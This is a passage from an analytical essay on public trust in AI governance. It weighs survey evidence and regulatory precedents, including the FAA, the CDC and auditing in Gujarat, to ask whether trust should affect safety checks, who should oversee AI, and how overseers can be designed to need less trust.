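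A deeper difficulty is that a weekend of briefings leaves participants better informed than the public they represent, as intended. Their conclusions are evidence of what people would accept if they were well informed, but the rest of the public has not agreed to anything. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and a 2018 referendum then let all voters decide.

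Opening the discussion to everyone creates the opposite problem, because participants choose themselves. When Britain held an open debate on GM crops in 2003, the people who sent in their views were far more hostile to the crops than those in a representative survey. California also opened its discussion to everyone, inviting all residents to join an online programme on AI in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the most popular themes included holding companies accountable for harm and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state will use the recommendations as guidance.

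In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly representative of humanity to help set the pace of AI development. They argue that rival companies and countries would all gain from slowing down together, but that each fears the others will cheat. Independent evaluators could check what the companies do, but evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' own thresholds wouldn't reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of both companies and governments might. Governments would still have to act on its decisions, and if it had no power over releases, it could advise on them but not give or withhold consent.

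### Whether high trust could justify lighter checks

Even if low trust can delay a release, high trust shouldn't let a developer release a system sooner by skipping safety checks. Similarly, a patient can stop an operation by refusing consent, but giving consent doesn't excuse the surgeon from sterilising the instruments. Informed consent also depends on checks, because even a public that trusts the developer can't knowingly accept a dangerous fault that nobody has looked for.

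Letting high trust justify lighter checks would also protect countries very unequally. Morning Consult puts ChatGPT's net trust score at 80 in Nigeria and 3 in Canada, so Nigerians would get less thorough testing of the same product than Canadians, even though their trust doesn't make it safer.

Consent can justify lighter checks when the people who agree are the only ones at risk. Since 2018, US law has let some patients with life-threatening illnesses take experimental drugs that have passed only the first phase of human trials. A developer could similarly offer an unfinished AI tutor to adult volunteers who had read a list of its known faults. It would need each volunteer's agreement, and a national trust score couldn't substitute for that. Volunteers' consent wouldn't justify lighter checks on a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the weapon could harm people who hadn't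 agreed to the risk.

A regulator might also check a developer less often after years of accurate reports and clean inspections, as customs officials do with importers that have good compliance records. This would reward the developer's record, however well known the company was.

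## Trust as a guide to who should oversee AI

Trust can't show that an AI system is safe, so someone has to check. The overseer might be a government agency, an international body or a panel of experts. Public trust may matter more in choosing an overseer than in licensing a developer, because an overseer achieves little if nobody accepts its judgements, whereas a model can be good even if nobody trusts it.

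### Two claims about trusted overseers

The argument for appointing a trusted overseer makes two claims. The first is that such an overseer works better, because people obey its rules, bring it information and believe its verdicts. The second is that it has a better right to the role, because the people under its power are willing to rely on it. Evidence from other regulators can test the first claim, but no survey can settle the second, because it is about legitimacy.

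In Pew's 2025 global survey, Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI almost as much as they trusted their own country. Even if they had trusted the EU slightly more, that would not have given it the right to license companies in California, because Americans can't vote out the EU's leaders or change its laws.

An overseer also doesn't need the public's trust to have a right to its role. A court that most of the country distrusts still has the right to decide cases, provided that it got its powers lawfully and voters can change the law through their representatives. Widespread distrust may be a sign of a real problem, such as companies having picked the overseer's members, but that problem would count against the overseer even if hardly anyone knew about it. The second claim is therefore much weaker than the first. At most, it gives a reason to choose the more trusted of two candidates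 that are equally lawful and competent.

### Whether trust makes a regulator work better

Studies of epidemics support the first claim. Borisova, Frye and colleagues (2022), in *Fear, Trust and Demand for Regulation*, cite research linking trust in institutions to compliance with Covid-19 rules in European regions, and trust in government to compliance with stay-at-home orders in US states. During Liberia's Ebola crisis, people who distrusted the government were far less likely to follow its restrictions. These are correlations, and places with higher trust may differ in other ways, such as how many people can afford to stay at home.

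An AI regulator would mainly need a handful of frontier developers to hand over test results and obey its orders, rather than millions of people to change how they live. Fines can make those developers comply whatever the public thinks, and an agency that nobody trusts can still ban a model if the courts enforce the ban. But an agency's statement that a model is safe reassures only the people who believe it.

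A regulator can keep its legal power but lose the trust of other countries, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Other countries had long relied heavily on its judgement of American aircraft, but its approval was no longer enough for them. After the second crash, in March 2019, the agency at first said the aircraft was safe to fly, while China, the EU and others grounded it. The agency cleared a modified version in November 2020, but European regulators did their own review before clearing it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until 2023. Trade tensions may explain some of China's delay.

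The agency had lost the trust of other regulators, which a poll of American adults would not have measured. An AI overseer would similarly depend on the trust of foreign governments, rival developers that want to know everyone is following the same rules, and employees deciding whether to report a fault. A trusted overseer probably works better, but the general public's trust is only part of what it needs.

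### What people say they want

Gillespie and colleagues asked people in 47 countries how far they agreed that AI systems "should be regulated by" each of five parties.

| Who should regulate AI | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
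| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

The shares who agreed with each option add up to 345%, so respondents endorsed between three and four of the five options on average. At least 29% wanted both industry and a dedicated regulator to oversee AI (65 + 64 − 100). These answers show broad support for regulation but are much weaker evidence of who people think should do it.

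In August 2026, Just Capital asked 1,000 Americans to choose who should be responsible for monitoring AI safety. The largest share, 23%, chose a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Another 18% chose an industry coalition, 13% an international board of industry experts, and 11% an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress. A further 20% weren't sure, which leaves about 15% for a bipartisan congressional committee. Among daily AI users, 47% chose the coalition or the association, compared with 29% of all respondents.

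A dedicated regulator therefore comes last in one survey and first in the other, so a campaigner could cite whichever result suited the argument. The samples differ, and the FDA gave Just Capital's respondents a familiar example. Mentioning enforcement powers may also increase support. In Britain, 89% supported an independent AI regulator "with enforcement powers" in polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*.

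In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. But "involved" can mean very little. Of the eight policy areas the survey covered, privacy and child safety were the only two where a majority wanted the government to have more than a minimal role.

The best evidence on how much people care who regulates AI comes from a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between proposals with randomly varied features. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

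People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Government-written rules and international rules each added only about three points. Appearing first on the screen added about 12 points. The random design keeps this order effect from distorting the other results, but the effect suggests that many people had no firm view about who should regulate.

The preference for government is small on average, and it also varies by country and task. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government to firms, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, people favoured government for rules on AI in policing and warfare, but not for rules on AI in the workplace.

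### Wanting regulation from a government one distrusts

In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. At least 51% therefore wanted the government involved without saying they trusted it to decide. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes the same pattern in its own US polling, with strong support for guardrails but little confidence in government or industry to deliver them.

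*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers an explanation for similar attitudes to business in general. In its economic model, some people are "uncivic" and harm everyone else when they run a business, for example by polluting. Voters can have officials restrict who may start a business, but uncivic officials take bribes. Voters who expect most entrepreneurs to be uncivic still want the restrictions, because having corrupt officials enforce them does less damage than leaving business unrestricted.

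The reasoning comes down to a simple comparison. Regulation is worth having if

p × H > c,

where H is the harm companies would do without it, p is the share of that harm the regulator would prevent, and c is what the regulator costs, including waste and corruption. Suppose two people both think a government regulator would prevent only 20% of the harm from AI and would cost 10 units. One distrusts the companies and expects 100 units of harm, so the regulator would prevent 20 and be worth having. The other expects 30 units, so it would prevent only six and not be worth the cost. They disagree about regulation although they think equally badly of the government.

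Aghion and colleagues tested the idea with international surveys that asked, on a ten-point scale, whether people should take more responsibility for themselves or the government should take more. People with no confidence in major companies were 0.20 points closer to the government end than other people. Having no confidence in civil servants made almost no difference (0.03 points, standard error 0.04). The pattern fits the model, but the effect is small and the question is about welfare at least as much as regulation.

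Borisova and colleagues surveyed more than 23,000 people in Russia in 2020 and found, by contrast, that those who trusted institutions more wanted more Covid-19 rules. Among people who were very afraid of the virus, however, demand for rules was high whether or not they trusted the government. That fits the formula, since fear raises H until even a poor regulator seems worthwhile.

The evidence is mixed on whether trust in government predicts support for regulating AI. Bullock and colleagues linked trust in government to support for restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked more generally whether AI requires regulation, and found that seeing AI as risky predicted the answer but trust in government didn't. Trust did predict whom people wanted as the regulator. Those with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred it to technology firms, and even people who trusted the firms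 slightly preferred the government.

People may also want laws without wanting officials to have much discretion. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents put holding companies legally liable for harm in their top three, making it the most popular answer. Courts could do much of that without a new agency. Low trust in government is therefore a poor argument against regulating AI, but it is a reason to think carefully about how much power to give any one official.

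### Appointing the most trusted body

Choosing the body people trust most is the simplest way to use trust, but that body may not be suited to overseeing AI. Universities, the most trusted institutions in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, have no power to enter a company's offices or demand its records. A legislature could grant them those powers, but people trust universities to do research, and universities might lose that trust if they banned a popular product or investigated a company that funds their laboratories.

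The institutions people trust most may lack the expertise to oversee AI. The de Beaumont Foundation's *Trust in CDC falls* reports that 70% of Americans trust local public health agencies, while 50% trust the national agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But a county health department can't track an epidemic across the country, and few local governments could test a frontier AI model, however much their residents trusted them.

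The rule also fails when different groups trust different bodies, because it gives no way to decide whose trust counts. Machine-learning researchers rated the United Nations well above tech companies in 2019, whereas the US public had rated it below tech companies in 2018. An international regulator would need the most cooperation from the United States and China, which have the leading developers. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, these were the only two of the seven countries where people didn't favour international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

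A national agency may lose its supporters' trust after an election. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year*, about 75% of Americans trusted the CDC's health recommendations from 2022 to 2025, but 50% did a year into the new administration. Among Democrats, the share fell from 92% to 34%. During the pandemic, Republicans had been the ones to lose trust, and KFF, a health research organisation, called the recent shifts a "notable reversal" of that pattern.

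Party loyalty isn't the whole explanation, because the agency's conduct changed too. The administration cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children. *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*, an article from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, says that officials revised vaccine policy without supporting evidence. If so, some of the trust that people lost had been warranted, since it fell when the agency became less trustworthy. A rule based on trust scores would treat an agency that politicians had damaged the same as one that had merely come under an unpopular president.

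Lost trust can still have serious consequences. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii began issuing their own joint vaccine recommendations. If states stopped accepting a federal AI regulator's verdicts, developers could face several competing sets of safety tests.

Trust is more useful later, once a government has listed the bodies with enough expertise, legal power and independence to do the job. It could then ask whether the people who must act on each body's verdicts would accept them. A low trust score would be a reason to find out what people object to and whether the government can fix it.

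### Designs that need less trust

No overseer is likely to keep everyone's trust for long, so it helps to design one that people don't have to rely on so heavily.

Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, found that Americans trust independent experts and non-profits more than government or industry to oversee it. But experts who audit AI companies may not be independent of them if the companies pay for the audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment that instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories polluted less.

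AI regulators could copy most of this, but randomly assigning auditors to developers would help less if only two or three organisations could test the most advanced models. Developers could learn what each auditor looks for, and an auditor might hesitate to offend a company it was bound to audit again.

A mixed board relies on several groups, such as officials, academics and industry engineers. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who gave another answer picked a multinational or public-private partnership. The question was about running AI systems rather than regulating them, so the result is only weak evidence that people would accept a mixed board as a regulator.

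There is a better argument for mixed boards than their popularity. Suppose a company or politician has a 20% chance of capturing any one member. If the members' weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of capturing at least two out of three is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%,

half the risk of relying on one person. If the same president can dismiss all three, or the same company funds them, they may all give way together and the risk is still 20%. A board whose members merely have different job titles may offer no protection at all.

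Fixed terms can stop one president from choosing the whole board, but only if the terms are long enough. If they are staggered evenly, a president fills about

seats × 4 ÷ length of term

seats in four years. The Federal Trade Commission has five seats with seven-year terms, so a president fills about three, which is a majority. The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats with 14-year terms, so a president fills only two unless members leave early. Fixed terms also depend on presidents respecting them or courts enforcing them. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the trade commission's two Democratic members before their terms had ended.

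Publishing findings lets outsiders check an overseer's work. British governments reassured the public about "mad cow disease" for years before admitting that it had probably spread to people. Britain then set up its Food Standards Agency in 2000. The agency's board makes policy decisions in open meetings, so anyone can hear the reasons.

An AI overseer couldn't be as open, because details of a dangerous model might help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are an example. One remedy would be to let a second group see the full evidence and publish whether it agrees. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but two groups would have to miss a mistake instead of one.

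### Trust as a measure of the overseer's performance

Once an overseer is at work, surveys can show how well people think it is doing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, regularly surveys trust in public institutions. Its *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that across 33 member countries an average of 40% had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% had low or no trust. The United States didn't take part, but Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* gives a figure of 27% for an identical question, which would rank the United States 31st out of 39 countries.

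People in the OECD survey tended to trust the police, the courts and the civil service significantly more than the national government. A general question about government would therefore be a poor measure of trust in an AI agency, and surveys would need to ask about the agency separately. Even then, a change in its score might only reflect the public mood, so it helps to compare the agency with similar bodies. For example, trust in the CDC fell by about 25 points between 2025 and 2026, while trust in state public health agencies fell by 14, from 80% to 66%. Roughly 11 points of the CDC's fall therefore seem specific to it, or more if its troubles also reduced trust in the state agencies.

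Specific questions are even more useful. CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls* reports a KFF poll in which only 32% of Americans were confident that agencies such as the CDC and FDA would act without outside pressure. That result points to a problem with independence, which better test results or more scientists wouldn't solve.

The OECD says its survey captures how people receive government action compared with what they expected, and complements indicators of how well systems perform in practice. An AI overseer would need such indicators even more than most public bodies, because few people would deal with it directly. Useful indicators would include how often serious faults were found in models it had cleared, how quickly it acted on incident reports, and how often outside reviewers disagreed with its findings.

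Tying the agency's budget or its director's job to public trust would be a mistake, for the same reason that tying developers' licences to it would be. Announcing a dangerous fault can reduce trust in the agency, so it would learn not to announce them.

Surveys of the people who deal with the overseer would be more informative, provided each group's results were reported separately. Auditors could say whether it acts on their warnings, and developers' employees could say whether they would feel safe reporting a problem to it. Rising trust among company executives would be harder to interpret, since they might have found the overseer fair or merely easy to satisfy. If auditors' trust fell at the same time, the second explanation would be more likely.
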